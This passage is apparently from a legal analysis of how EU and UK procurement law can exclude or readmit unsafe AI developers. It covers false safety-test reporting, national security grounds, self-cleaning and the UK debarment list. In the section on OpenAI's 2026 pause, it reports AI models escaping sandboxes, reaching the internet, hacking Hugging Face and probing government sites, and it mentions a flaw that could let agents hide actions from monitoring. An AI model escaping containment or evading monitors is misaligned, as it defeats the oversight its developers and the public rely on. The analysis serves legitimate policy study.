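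The doctors find 42 dangerous answers from Tarnfield's model. Tarnfield trains the model on the same questions, reruns the test itself and gets 6. The lower count shows little about safety, because the model has seen the questions. Tarnfield reports 6 as the doctors' result and wins by 82 points to 76. If it had reported 42, it would have scored 67 points and lost.

Under EU law, a buyer could use Article 57(4)(i), since 15 points plainly had a material influence on the award. The buyer would not have to prove that the bidder lied, because negligence is enough. A bid manager who copied the figure from a spreadsheet without asking where it came from would probably have been negligent.

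Paragraph 13 should apply under UK law, because the result was inaccurate and the undeserved points gave Tarnfield an unfair advantage. Whether it would apply to an innocent mistake is less certain. Under the Act, a supplier "might" act improperly by giving inaccurate information, so a buyer could decide that a typing error was not improper.

The false figure would have given Tarnfield no unfair advantage if the trust had only required a score of 50 or lower and given no points for doing better, because both 42 and 6 would pass. The trust would then have to rely on professional misconduct and show that Tarnfield's staff knew the figure was wrong.

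The position is less clear if Tarnfield lies and still loses. Suppose it scores 70, including the 15 undeserved points, and the rival wins with 76. Paragraph 13 requires an advantage "in relation to" the award, but does not require the supplier to have won. Tarnfield would argue that it gained no advantage because the extra points did not change the result. But a runner who takes a short cut and comes second has still had an unfair advantage, and it makes sense to read paragraph 13 the same way. That reading also prevents a developer from escaping exclusion just because its rival was better.

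If the trust discovers the false result before awarding the contract, a separate rule in section 30 of the Act applies. The trust must exclude Tarnfield if it cannot remove the advantage gained from the false result in any other way. It could probably do so by scoring the bid again with the true figure, but it could still consider excluding Tarnfield for dishonesty. Other buyers could also consider excluding Tarnfield from later tenders because of the lie, since paragraph 13 covers improper conduct in "any procurement".

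AI developers can mislead buyers without inventing a number. Tarnfield might report the best of five test runs, leave out the tests that went badly, or give results for an older version of the model. If the buyer's question was vague, a bidder can easily say that its misleading answer was accurate. A buyer can make such tricks easier to prove by asking for every run, the exact version tested and a copy of the results sent directly by the testers.

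Neither regime's tender grounds cover statements a developer makes only to the general public. If Tarnfield's release report exaggerates how long outside experts tested a model, paragraph 13 does not apply until Tarnfield relies on the report in a bid. The buyer can bring that about by asking every bidder how long outside experts tested its model.

### Threats to UK national security

Paragraph 14 of Schedule 7 gives a buyer discretion to exclude a supplier if it concludes that the supplier, or someone connected with it, "poses a threat" to the UK's national security. The mandatory ground, in paragraph 35 of the *Procurement Act 2023, Schedule 6* (2023), applies only to particular kinds of contract, such as those for certain goods or sites. A buyer can apply it only if a minister has decided to put the supplier on the debarment list.

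Most buyers also need a minister's agreement before they use the discretionary ground. They apply through the National Security Unit for Procurement, which is part of the Cabinet Office. The Cabinet Office's *The National Security Unit for Procurement* (2025) says the unit works closely with the intelligence community. Government departments do not need agreement but must consult the unit. *Exclusions Annex 2*, the government's guidance on these grounds, says a referral may take around two months. Even if the minister agrees, the buyer makes the final decision.

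Under the guidance, a buyer should first check whether its procurement is sensitive, for example because the supplier would get access to critical infrastructure, secret material or very large sets of personal data. If it is, the buyer asks whether the supplier could pose a threat, whether the threat is continuing or likely to recur, and finally whether to exclude the supplier from this procurement. It must also consider whether security controls in the contract would be enough. A council buying software to summarise planning applications would probably stop at the sensitivity check.

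The guidance sets four conditions for a potential threat, and a supplier must meet them all:

- a foreign state owns, controls or influences it, or it is based in a country with laws or restrictions that raise security concerns
- that state or country is known to try to harm the UK's national security, or to act in ways that do
- its products are attractive to attackers or have known weaknesses
- it sells to sensitive customers

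One question in the guidance is whether the supplier has "shortcomings in security practices or policies", which could describe a careless AI developer. But such shortcomings cannot make a supplier a threat unless it is also linked to a hostile state.

### Stolen weights and dangerous models

A developer with poor security could have its model's weights stolen. These are the numbers the model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model and remove its safeguards. Suppose Tarnfield keeps the weights of its most capable model on a poorly protected server, and a hostile state steals them and uses the model to find weaknesses in British power stations.

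The guidance covers this kind of harm. Its list of dangers to national security includes helping hostile actors to improve their military, intelligence or technological capability. Under the guidance, buyers should also consider weaknesses in a supplier's cybersecurity. Paragraph 14 does not mention foreign ownership or hostile intent, so the Act could also cover a company that poses a threat without meaning to.

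However, Tarnfield is a private company with no ties to a hostile state, so it would not meet the first two conditions in the guidance. The guidance is also about attackers who exploit public contracts. Refusing Tarnfield the contract does little to protect the weights if the thieves can take them whether or not a council buys the product. The argument for exclusion would be stronger if Tarnfield were to store secret government data on the same badly protected servers, because the contract itself would then give the attackers an opportunity.

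A dangerous capability is harder still to fit under this ground. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, a minister could reasonably think that a developer that cannot control its agents endangers the country. But the most capable models from several companies can help with hacking, and ministers want to buy some of them. If that capability alone made a developer a threat, the government might have to treat many of its preferred suppliers as excludable.

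A narrower version of the argument is more convincing. Suppose Tarnfield's own tests show that its model reliably helps with nerve agents, the AI Security Institute confirms this, and Tarnfield keeps selling the model to anonymous customers without safeguards. The danger then comes from Tarnfield's decisions as well as the technology. The words "poses a threat" naturally cover this, and British courts usually give ministers considerable freedom to judge what threatens national security.

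A minister can depart from the guidance for good reason. The Cabinet Office's *National Security Debarment Protocol Summary* (2026), which describes how ministers consider suppliers for the debarment list, is worded more loosely than the guidance. It lists foreign control, technical weakness and sensitive customers as broad areas of assessment, and deliberately leaves national security undefined. Paragraph 14 could therefore cover an extremely careless developer with no foreign ties, but a buyer is unlikely to get a minister's agreement unless the government changes the guidance.

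For now, the ground applies differently to equally careless developers. A company controlled by a hostile government could lose a sensitive contract partly because it protected its model weights badly, while a British or American company with equally poor security would probably keep its contract.

### Procurement Policy Note 025

In June 2026 the government named AI, shipbuilding, steel and energy infrastructure as sectors critical to national security. The *Guidance to Procurement Policy Note 025* (2026) applies to central government departments, their agencies and similar public bodies, and covers AI purchases of £5 million or more that involve hardware such as chips and data centres, essential services such as energy and health, or sensitive personal data. Buyers should assess the security implications before they start and talk to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology,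 which leads on AI.

The policy creates no new exclusion ground and does not describe unsafe developers as a security threat. Its stated concern about AI is that the UK might lose access to computing power it needs, because a few global suppliers control the most advanced hardware. A developer could be a very reliable source of computing power and still release untested models.

It mainly encourages buyers to consider the Act's national security exemption, which lets them take a contract partly or wholly outside the normal rules. Its only advice on exclusion is to check the debarment list even when using the exemption.

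According to *Exclusions Annex 2*, the exclusion rules do not apply to exempted contracts, so a department that exempts a sensitive AI contract no longer has to check whether Tarnfield is excludable. It also has more freedom to choose a supplier, and may be able to pass over Tarnfield without proving a ground for exclusion. It must still respect trade agreements, which protect many foreign suppliers from discrimination. The exemption could therefore help a careful department avoid an unsafe developer, but it could also make it easier for a careless department to hire one.

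### High-risk suppliers in EU law

The directive has no separate security ground for exclusion, but the procurement reform that the Commission proposed in September 2026 may add one for suppliers whose reliability on security is in doubt. In a separate proposal of 20 January 2026, the European Commission's *The Cybersecurity Act 2* (2026) would exclude "high-risk suppliers" from some public contracts. Digital Policy Alert's *Public procurement blacklisting in Proposal for a Regulation* (2026) lists this second proposal as under deliberation.

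The exclusion would apply to components for key computer and communications systems. Hogan Lovells' *EU Cybersecurity Act 2.0 proposal* describes these as systems that organisations in 18 critical sectors, including energy, health and public administration, depend on. An AI model built into a power grid's control system might count as such a component, but a chatbot for writing press releases almost certainly would not.

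A supplier's home country matters far more than the supplier's own conduct. According to DLA Piper's *EU Commission looks to strengthen EU cybersecurity resilience and capabilities* (2026), the Commission would consider whether that country requires companies to report software weaknesses to its authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them, whether it has independent courts and democratic controls, and whether hostile hackers operate from there. CMS's *The CSA2* describes the targeted risks as "non-technical", arising from dependence and influence as well as from faults in code.

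BIIA's *The next link in supply chain regulation* reports that a listed supplier could ask for a new assessment if it could show a change in where it is established, who controls it or who owns it. Better security is not among those grounds, so a listed developer could greatly improve its security and still remain on the list. The proposal would also pose little risk to an EU-owned developer with very poor security.

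### The route that needs least proof

The table assumes that the time limits have not expired and, for the UK, that the problem is continuing or likely to recur.

| Kind of AI safety failure | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking a binding AI law | Grave professional misconduct, using the AI Office's findings | Professional misconduct, using a regulator's ruling |
| Breaking one's own safety framework or a signed code | Failed contract, if the contract included the promise and the breach led to a sanction; otherwise grave professional misconduct | Failed contract, on similar conditions; otherwise professional misconduct |
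| Misstating safety testing | Misleading information, if the developer gave it in a tender; otherwise grave professional misconduct | Acting improperly, if it brought an unfair advantage in a tender; otherwise professional misconduct |
| Failing safety terms in a public contract | Failed contract, after the buyer's own assessment | Failed contract, using the first authority's published notice |
| An accident that breaks no rule | Usually none | Poor performance, if the developer had a chance to fix the problem and did not |

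The UK's poor-performance rule is the only one of these grounds that might cover an accident that was not the developer's fault. If Tarnfield's model gives a patient dangerous advice that nobody could have foreseen, the hospital can tell Tarnfield it is dissatisfied and give it a month to correct the model. If Tarnfield tries and fails, other buyers may exclude it even though it broke no rule. Their reason would be that the product is still unsafe, which is a better reason than the original accident.

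## Self-cleaning: how a supplier regains eligibility

A developer that falls under one of these grounds can still compete for the contract if it has put things right, but EU and UK law set different tests for this.

### The EU's three conditions

Under Article 57(6) of the directive, a supplier may give the buyer evidence that it is reliable despite the ground for exclusion. It must prove three things:

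1. It has paid compensation for any damage its misconduct caused, or has undertaken to pay.
2. It has clarified the facts comprehensively by actively cooperating with the investigating authorities.
3. It has taken concrete technical, organisational and personnel measures that are suitable for preventing further misconduct.

The supplier must prove all three, so a company that refuses to pay its victims cannot regain eligibility by improving its testing procedures. Recital 102's examples of the third condition include cutting ties with the people involved, reorganising staff and setting up an internal audit. Tarnfield might dismiss the head of product who ordered the early release, give its safety staff a veto over future releases, and have auditors check every month that nobody has bypassed that veto.

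The buyer weighs these measures against the gravity and circumstances of the misconduct. It must let the supplier compete if the measures are sufficient, and explain its reasons if they are not. A useful explanation would identify the specific shortcoming, for example that sales managers can still overrule the safety team, so that Tarnfield could fix it before the next tender or challenge the decision in court.

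A company cannot use Article 57(6) while a final court judgment bars it from public contracts. The Commission's leaked draft would also have denied self-cleaning to suppliers convicted of the listed crimes.

### How much a buyer may demand

The second condition mentions only "investigating authorities", and a supplier may have good reasons to tell a buyer as little as possible. In *Vossloh Laeis* (C-124/17), the German cartel case, Munich's municipal utility was suing the railway equipment maker Vossloh Laeis for the harm the cartel had done to it, and the company wanted to bid for the utility's new contracts. Anything the company handed over could help the utility's lawsuit. Vossloh Laeis had cooperated with the competition authority but would not show the utility the decision that fined it.

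The Court of Justice held that German law could require the company to cooperate with the buyer too. IR Global's *Public Procurement* explains that a bidder cannot rely only on its cooperation with the competition authority. But the law firm Fieldfisher notes that the buyer may ask only for what is "absolutely necessary" to check the supplier's reliability. The Court thought asking for the fining decision met this test, even though the decision might help the buyer win damages. Sanchez-Graells's *Bid rigging, self-cleaning, leniency and claims for damages* discusses the Advocate General's earlier opinion, which also dealt with the limits on demands for full cooperation.

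After a fine under the AI Act, a buyer could ask Tarnfield for the Commission's decision and for its new rules on who approves a release, but would struggle to justify asking for the model's weights or ten years of the safety team's emails. Full results from a weapons test could themselves be dangerous, so it would usually be better to ask for a summary that the AI Office had confirmed.

### When a supplier must volunteer its evidence

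In October 2016 the Flemish Region in Belgium rejected a bid from two construction companies to rebuild a road junction, saying they had seriously and repeatedly broken earlier contracts with it. It had not asked them what they had changed since, and argued that they should have volunteered the information. In the resulting case, *RTS infra* (C-387/19), the Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber) of 14 January 2021* (2021) settled two questions about Article 57(6).

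On the first question, the Court held that a supplier can provide its evidence at any stage before the buyer decides on the award. A member state may require bidders to include the evidence in their tenders, but only if the requirement is clear in national law and the buyer draws attention to it in the tender documents. Belgium's rule took effect in June 2017, months after the exclusion, so the companies could reasonably expect the buyer to ask them for the evidence. They still had a duty to tell the buyer about the misconduct itself.

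The second question was whether companies could rely on Article 57(6) when Belgium had missed the deadline to put it into national law. The Court held that they could, because the provision is clear and unconditional enough to have "direct effect". This means that a national court must apply it against a public body even without national legislation.

The Belgian court had also pointed out that bidders may not foresee what a buyer will call grave misconduct, and that few companies want to hand over a list of their own failures. This problem is worse for AI developers. A builder knows that a terminated contract looks bad, but Tarnfield cannot easily tell whether a buyer will object that it cut an evaluation from six weeks to two. If it has to volunteer evidence of its reforms, it can keep quiet and lose the chance to present them, or it can disclose a failure the buyer might never have noticed.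 Buyers could remove most of this guesswork by listing the kinds of safety failure they want bidders to address.

### Section 58 of the UK Act

Section 58 of the Procurement Act 2023 lists matters that a buyer may consider when it decides whether the circumstances behind a ground are continuing or likely to occur again:

- evidence that the supplier took them seriously, for example by paying compensation
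- steps it has taken to prevent a repeat, such as changing managers or introducing new procedures and training
- commitments to take such steps, or to give others the information or access they need to check them
- the time since the circumstances last occurred
- any other evidence, explanation or factor that the buyer considers appropriate

The supplier can use its right to be heard to argue that no exclusion ground applies, that the problem is over, or both. A UK buyer has to hear the supplier whatever the tender documents say, so it could not have excluded a supplier without hearing from it first, as the Flemish Region did.

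A buyer's requests for evidence must be proportionate to the nature and complexity of the matter. The Welsh Government suggests that a buyer could ask about a company-wide reform programme after professional misconduct, but might need only a summary of payroll changes after a breach of minimum wage law. The buyer can also ask the supplier to pay for an independent audit of its reforms if this is proportionate, reasonable and necessary.

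Under the guidance, promises carry less weight than action and are not enough on their own. They should be specific, have deadlines and be monitored. Time alone is not enough either, particularly if the supplier had no opportunity to repeat its mistake. If Tarnfield released no models for a year, a buyer can therefore learn very little from the absence of incidents that year. Near misses are better evidence, so if Tarnfield's records show that a sales manager tried to skip a test in May and the new rules stopped him, the buyer should take that into account.

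### Conditions and forecasts

| | EU: Article 57(6) | UK: section 58 |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation | Required for any damage caused, though an undertaking to pay is enough | One sign that the supplier took the matter seriously |
| Cooperation | Required with investigators, and with the buyer if national law says so | Not on the list, but the guidance tells buyers to consider it |
| Preventive measures | Required, and they must be concrete | The buyer may consider steps already taken and commitments |
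| Time since the misconduct | Not a condition, but exclusion has a maximum length | On the list, but weak evidence by itself |
| Evenly balanced evidence | The supplier loses | The supplier should win on the Act's wording, though the guidance puts the burden on it |

The two tests can give opposite results. If Tarnfield had reformed thoroughly but offered no compensation to a hospital that its model harmed, it would fail the EU's first condition, but a UK buyer could decide that the unpaid claim is a matter for the courts.

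Suppose Tarnfield pays the hospital within a week, gives the AI Office every document and adopts sensible new release rules, all in the month before it bids. An EU buyer could accept this, because Tarnfield has met each condition. A UK buyer might reasonably say that nobody has yet had a reason to break the new rules, so it cannot predict how Tarnfield will behave when somebody has one.

### Compensation when the harm is spread widely

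The EU condition works best when a victim can claim compensation, but AI safety failures often have no such victim. If Tarnfield releases a model without running its weapons tests and nobody misuses it, there is no damage to compensate. The directive refers to damage "caused", so a buyer could not demand money for the risk alone.

Widespread harm is harder to compensate. Suppose Tarnfield's chatbot gives 40,000 people wrong advice about a medicine. Most ignore it, 300 complain, and 12 can prove that it made them ill. Tarnfield could satisfy a buyer by undertaking to pay every valid claim and setting up a simple way to make one, without having to guess what the other 39,700 people suffered. But if fraudsters use the model to write convincing messages that cost thousands of people €50 each, the victims will not know which company's model wrote them. Tarnfield may not know either, so an undertaking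 to pay valid claims would cost it almost nothing.

The condition is therefore hardest on a developer that does limited, traceable harm, and easiest on one whose harm nobody can trace. A buyer cannot correct this by asking for a donation to a safety charity, because that would compensate nobody. In the UK, a donation could count as a sign that Tarnfield took the matter seriously, but €1 million is less than five hours' revenue for a company with an annual turnover of €2 billion.

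### Cooperation when nobody has power to investigate

In the EU, the AI Office can investigate breaches of Article 55, and Tarnfield can prove it cooperated by showing what it handed over and when. But a broken voluntary promise may fall outside every regulator's powers, and in the UK no regulator can compel a developer to explain why it skipped a weapons test.

Because there is no investigator, Tarnfield cannot be faulted for failing to cooperate with one. But the directive also requires it to have clarified the facts "in a comprehensive manner", and cooperation is the means of doing so. The better reading is that Tarnfield must still give a full account, at least to the buyer. After *Vossloh Laeis*, a buyer could fairly ask the supplier for more in such a case, because there is no official decision to read.

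UK guidance defines cooperation as help "above and beyond what the law requires", a definition borrowed from the Serious Fraud Office, which prosecutes major fraud. That definition is not much use where the law requires nothing, because any help at all would meet it. The buyer could instead ask whether Tarnfield let independent investigators interview staff, read internal messages and publish their findings without its approval. An inquiry that Tarnfield commissioned, edited and summarised itself should carry little weight.

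### Judging a technical fix without a laboratory

A council cannot tell whether a new filter stops a model from helping with nerve agents. It can require an audit, but the cost has to suit the contract. A £60,000 audit would be hard to justify for a £150,000 chatbot but easy for a £40 million benefits system. Sharing the work would help. Recital 102 lets member states give the assessment of self-cleaning to a central authority rather than each buyer, so one expert body could examine Tarnfield's reforms for every ministry and council in the country. In the UK, nothing prevents a second buyer from considering an audit the first one obtained.

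Organisational changes are easier for a layperson to check. The council could ask for the records of Tarnfield's last three releases and see who signed them off, whether testing came first, and whether the safety team had ever refused one. If the team has a veto but has never used it in 20 releases, the council should ask why, though there may be an innocent explanation.

Technical fixes for AI also become outdated unusually fast. A construction firm can use sound accounting rules for years, but a filter that works on a model released in spring may fail on the more capable one that replaces it in summer. The buyer should therefore give more weight to a process that Tarnfield repeats for every model than to a repair of one model. A commitment to commission a new audit before each major release could be worth more than one very thorough audit now, provided Tarnfield has already shown it will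 act on the results.

### The OpenAI pause

On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access during training, when it should have had none. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's admission that its safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that an activity is safe enough) had assumed this could not happen. OpenAI stopped the affected training run and then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models.

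OpenAI used the pause to have teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The agents found previously unknown flaws, OpenAI fixed them, and training restarted on 1 October.

OpenAI set out its new safeguards in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It now trains its most capable models without live internet access, and a model must pass one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, says that the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI can also halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

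#### Whether a ground applied

The incident probably did not meet any of the grounds for exclusion. It did not arise from a public contract or a tender, and OpenAI disclosed it, so the grounds for failed contracts and false tenders do not fit. The AI Act generally does not cover research and testing before a model is on the market, although signatories to the Code of Practice are expected to manage risk throughout a model's life. A buyer might argue that weak containment breached that expectation, but would need the AI Office's help to prove it.

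OpenAI's own promises do not clearly provide a ground for exclusion either. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) announced in May, covers loss of control, security and incident response. But it deals with models that the AI Act covers, and a model still in training may not be one. The safety case contained an assumption that turned out to be wrong, which is different from deliberately breaking a promise. On the public facts, the September incident looks most like an accident that broke no rule.

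A buyer would have a better argument if it considered the whole year's events. OpenAI accepts in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that the Hugging Face hack in July began when its models got past the controls meant to isolate them. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a restricted environment for running it safely. A second containment failure within weeks could suggest serious negligence, which can amount to grave professional misconduct under EU law. The buyer would still have to show that OpenAI ignored a risk it understood, and none of these accounts suggests that it knew about the September gap beforehand.

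#### Whether OpenAI's steps would meet the EU conditions

Suppose, for the sake of argument, that an EU ministry did find serious negligence across both incidents.

No one has publicly identified any damage from the September incident. Hugging Face, however, is an identifiable victim, and OpenAI would have to show that it had caused the company no loss, or that it had paid or undertaken to pay compensation, for which a signed settlement would be enough.

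OpenAI has been fairly open about the facts. It published a report on the incident within about a week, and by late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported a claim by the AI evaluator Transluce that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried to hack a US Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this at the time, and a ministry that wanted a "comprehensive" account could reasonably ask whether it was true.

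The preventive measures are OpenAI's best evidence. They are concrete and already in use, and include technical changes and new review rules. OpenAI does not appear to have announced any dismissals, but a buyer should not insist on one if the cause was a faulty configuration rather than a reckless manager. The shift of resources to safety that Heath reported in August also counts as an organisational change.

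The ministry would lack independent confirmation. In a pilot review earlier in the year, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the ones affecting its production safeguards, but Reuters reported in October that the evaluators had not verified the fixes. The ministry could ask OpenAI to let them check. If they confirmed the fixes and OpenAI dealt with Hugging Face's losses, OpenAI should meet the EU test.

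#### Whether they would meet the UK test

A UK buyer would start from OpenAI's statement in September that it expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI develops and other problems emerge. On a quick reading, this looks like an admission that the circumstances are likely to recur.

But a pause is a safeguard, and a company that stops work when it finds a fault is behaving as a buyer would want. The buyer would also have to identify what must not recur. If the ground for exclusion was negligent containment, the question is whether OpenAI is likely to be negligent again. Another escape would not necessarily repeat the misconduct, because a more capable model might defeat careful precautions that every expert had approved.

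The two months between the restart and early December help OpenAI a little. The period is short, but OpenAI has been training models during it, so the new containment has had real opportunities to fail. OpenAI also has its strongest models test the containment continually. Any recorded failed escape attempts would be the kind of near miss that the Welsh Government tells buyers to take into account.

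OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published three days before the restart, called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said the company was still working on a framework. Buyers should therefore treat this part of the reform as a promise, give it less weight than measures already taken, and ask for a safety case that OpenAI has completed for a recent training run.

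On this evidence, a UK buyer could reasonably conclude that the negligence is not likely to recur, though the earlier failures make the decision close. A buyer that concluded otherwise could still let OpenAI compete, particularly for a product that does not run experimental agents.

### Whether self-cleaning makes exclusion toothless

Critics can fairly say that a large company can nearly always produce a compliance programme. It can hire a law firm, remove one executive and write a policy for much less than the contracts are worth. The buyer often wants the product and has few other suppliers, so it has a strong incentive to accept these reforms as sufficient. A developer might anticipate this and skip its tests, win customers from slower rivals and reform only if somebody finds out.

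Defenders of self-cleaning can reply that a fixed ban does less to reduce risk. A supplier that cannot shorten its exclusion has little reason to change, and after three years it can return to EU contracts with the same managers and practices. Article 57(6) gives it a reason to pay victims, explain what happened and fix the cause much sooner. It also protects developers that report their own failures. OpenAI's disclosures gave outsiders most of what they know about the September incident, and a law that treated such disclosures only as grounds for exclusion would lead companies to publish less.

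The OpenAI case shows that a developer can make substantial changes in less than two weeks, which weakens the argument for excluding a reformed supplier for years. It does not prove that the threat of exclusion produces reform, because no public buyer appears to have threatened the company, and it had many other reasons to act, including pressure from US lawmakers.

The defenders of self-cleaning have the better argument, because exclusion is meant to manage risk. But their argument depends on someone checking the supplier's reforms, and many buyers cannot check a technical fix. Without an auditor or a central expert body, these buyers may readmit a developer because it has a well-written policy.

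## The UK debarment list and its EU counterparts

A central body with the right experts could examine a developer once, so that each council doesn't have to do the same work alone. The UK has had such a body since February 2025. Its officials investigate suppliers, and a minister can then put a supplier on the debarment list, which every buyer must check. The list was still empty almost eighteen months later. The EU has no such list for national buyers, although it runs a system to protect its own budget, and some member states keep registers of offenders.

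### How a case begins

The National Security Unit for Procurement handles national security cases, and the Debarment Review Service (DRS) handles cases on every other exclusion ground. The DRS has been part of the Government Commercial Agency since 1 April 2026, according to the agency's *Debarment Review Service (DRS)*.

A case can start when a buyer excludes a supplier, which the buyer must report to the government within 30 days under section 59 of the Act, according to Local Government Lawyer. Anyone can also refer a supplier through an online form, and the DRS can open a case itself after a press report or a question in Parliament. A former Tarnfield employee could therefore report the skipped weapons tests even if no buyer had excluded the company.

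The DRS has no duty to investigate. Its officials follow the Cabinet Office's protocol, *Debarment Review Service* (2026), which sets three tests. They normally apply these tests without contacting the supplier.

Officials first ask whether the law allows an investigation. There must be a reasonable possibility that an exclusion ground applies, and the events must fall within the time limits. Officials must also work out which company in a corporate group to investigate.

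They then ask whether an investigation is a good idea. Reasons against one include the risk of prejudicing legal action, another authority being better placed to act, and major commercial negotiations or mergers. The DRS could reasonably leave the Grok images to the ICO, which is already investigating xAI.

Officials may also turn a case down if six months or less remain of the time limit. If Tarnfield's misconduct became public in March 2026 and the Act's three-year limit applies, they could do so from September 2028.

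If nothing weighs against an investigation, officials rate the case as low, medium or high risk on several criteria, and it normally needs at least one "high" to go further. Under the Cabinet Office's *Risk Assessment Framework V2.0*, the risk grows with the number, value and complexity of the supplier's public contracts. A start-up that sells one chatbot to one council might never reach the threshold, however badly it tested the product. Officials can still recommend taking such a case further for other compelling reasons, but only in exceptional cases.

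The third test is about timing. The DRS gives priority to cases that affect national priorities, but it does not interrupt a current investigation for a more urgent one. A Cabinet Office minister, usually the Parliamentary Secretary, then decides whether to investigate. In extraordinary circumstances, the Chief Secretary to the Prime Minister decides instead.

### The investigation and the minister's decision

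The supplier now receives a formal notice that names the exclusion ground and explains how and when the supplier can respond. The investigators can ask the supplier for documents and other help. According to the Cabinet Office's *Scope and remit of the Debarment Review Service (DRS)*, public buyers must by law answer the investigators' requests, but suppliers don't have to.

A supplier would still be unwise to refuse. Failure to cooperate is itself a mandatory ground if the minister considers it serious enough. If the DRS were investigating Tarnfield for professional misconduct, a discretionary ground, and Tarnfield withheld its test records, it could receive a mandatory listing for withholding them. An AI developer usually holds most of the evidence about its own testing, so this may be the investigators' most useful power.

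The investigators can also consult specialists from other public bodies. For Tarnfield, the obvious choice would be the AI Security Institute, which already tests models. However, the Cabinet Office has arranged its specialists by exclusion ground, covering subjects such as fraud, and no ground is specific to AI.

If a ground applies, the team examines the supplier's reforms and decides whether the problem is continuing or likely to recur. If it is neither, the supplier cannot go on the list. Otherwise, the team weighs what the Cabinet Office calls "relevant factors" and may still leave the supplier off the list. These factors include the supplier's existing contracts, the cost of replacing it, essential services, diplomatic considerations, and investment and productivity in the UK. They also include the reactions of the public, pressure groups, the media and members of Parliament.

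A large AI developer with contracts across twenty departments would be more likely to be investigated, because it could do more damage, but less likely to be listed, because all twenty departments would have to consider finding another supplier. A promise to build a data centre in the north of England could also count in the developer's favour, although it is unrelated to whether the developer tests its models.

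The minister first forms a provisional view, and the supplier then gets the draft report and can comment on it. Officials must also consult the Welsh and Northern Irish governments before any listing. The minister then makes a final decision. The report must state whether the supplier is excluded or excludable, on which ground, when the ground is expected to expire, whether the minister intends to list the supplier, and why. Instead of listing the supplier, the minister can have officials monitor whether it keeps its promises to reform.

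The government normally publishes the report whatever the outcome, though the minister can withhold parts of it to protect national security or sensitive commercial information. These reports may matter more to buyers of AI than the list does. If a report found Tarnfield excludable but the minister did not add it to the list, every council would still have the facts it needs to make its own decision.

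### Delay, challenge and removal

After deciding to list a supplier, the minister must wait eight working days before adding its name, counting the day on which officials notify the supplier. If they notified Tarnfield on Monday 4 October 2027, its name could go on the list on Thursday 14 October at the earliest.

During those eight days Tarnfield can ask a court to suspend the decision while the dispute continues, which is called interim relief. Once the minister knows of the application, he or she must keep Tarnfield's name off the list until the court has dealt with it. If the court grants a suspension, it can last until the end of an appeal.

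A supplier must begin an appeal within 30 days of when it knew, or should have known, of the decision. Suppliers from the UK and from countries with a relevant trade agreement can appeal, but only on the ground that the minister made a material mistake of law. That ground would be much better suited to arguing that a private safety framework is not a professional standard than to disputing a point of virology. A court would be unlikely to find a legal mistake if the minister preferred one respectable expert's view of a weapons test to another's.

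A successful appeal prevents or cancels the listing, and the minister must decide again. The court can also order the minister to repay what the supplier spent on bids that buyers rejected because of the minister's mistake, provided the supplier tried to keep those costs down (Welsh Government, 2025). A developer that wrongly lost a £40 million contract might therefore recover only the £200,000 it spent on the tender.

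A listed supplier can apply for removal at any time, but the minister has to consider the application only if circumstances have materially changed or it contains significant new information. A new chief executive and a year of properly tested releases should be enough to require the minister to consider Tarnfield's application, but not necessarily to get the company off the list.

| Stage | Who acts | Time limit |
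|---|---|---|
| Notice of an exclusion (section 59) | The buyer | 30 days |
| Decision to investigate (section 60) | A Cabinet Office minister, advised by the DRS or the security unit | None |
| Investigation and report (sections 60 and 61) | Officials, with the minister's approval | None |
| Decision to list (section 62) | The minister | None |
| Wait before listing (section 62) | The minister | Eight working days |
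| Interim relief (section 63) | The supplier applies to a court | Within the eight working days |
| Removal or revision (section 64) | The supplier applies to the minister | Any time |
| Appeal (section 65) | The supplier applies to a court | 30 days |

The deadlines bind buyers and suppliers much more than they bind the government. An investigation can last for years, and the supplier stays off the list throughout.

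### Security cases

The security unit follows a similar process. The minister can investigate without a referral if there are reasonable grounds to suspect a threat. The Cabinet Office expects to give most suppliers at least ten working days to comment on the draft report. Section 66 of the Act allows closed hearings, in which the supplier and its lawyers leave the courtroom while the judge hears sensitive evidence. Tarnfield might therefore never learn exactly why ministers thought its stolen model endangered the country.

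The Cabinet Office treats the decision in security cases as quasi-judicial, meaning that the minister should act much like a judge, and strictly excludes political considerations. This is hard to reconcile with its protocol for ordinary cases, under which investigators should consider how pressure groups and members of Parliament might react. A developer that lost an ordinary case after a newspaper campaign would point to the inconsistency between the two documents.

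### What a listing does

Buyers must check the list before letting a supplier take part in a procurement, at every later stage when they decide who continues, and before awarding the contract.

Buyers must exclude a supplier listed on a mandatory ground, with three main exceptions. Privately owned utilities can treat the supplier as merely excludable. A security listing covers only the kinds of contract it describes. A buyer can still award the supplier a contract without competition if there is an overriding public interest, such as certain defence needs or extreme urgency.

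When a supplier is listed on a discretionary ground, such as professional misconduct, each buyer decides whether to exclude it. Local Government Lawyer overstates the effect of listing when it describes buyers as having to reject listed suppliers "usually across the board". Still, the Cabinet Office tells buyers to let a supplier listed on a discretionary ground compete only for good reasons, such as few alternatives in the market, a contract critical to operations, or a low risk in the particular contract. A council that wanted Tarnfield to summarise planning applications could probably rely on the low risk.

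A discretionary listing would still make the council's decision much simpler. The minister would already have found that Tarnfield had committed misconduct and might do so again, so the council could read the published report and would only have to decide whether the risk matters for this contract.

An open investigation has no such effect. Buyers must not assume anything about its outcome, so they have to judge the supplier as they would have without it.

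### An empty list

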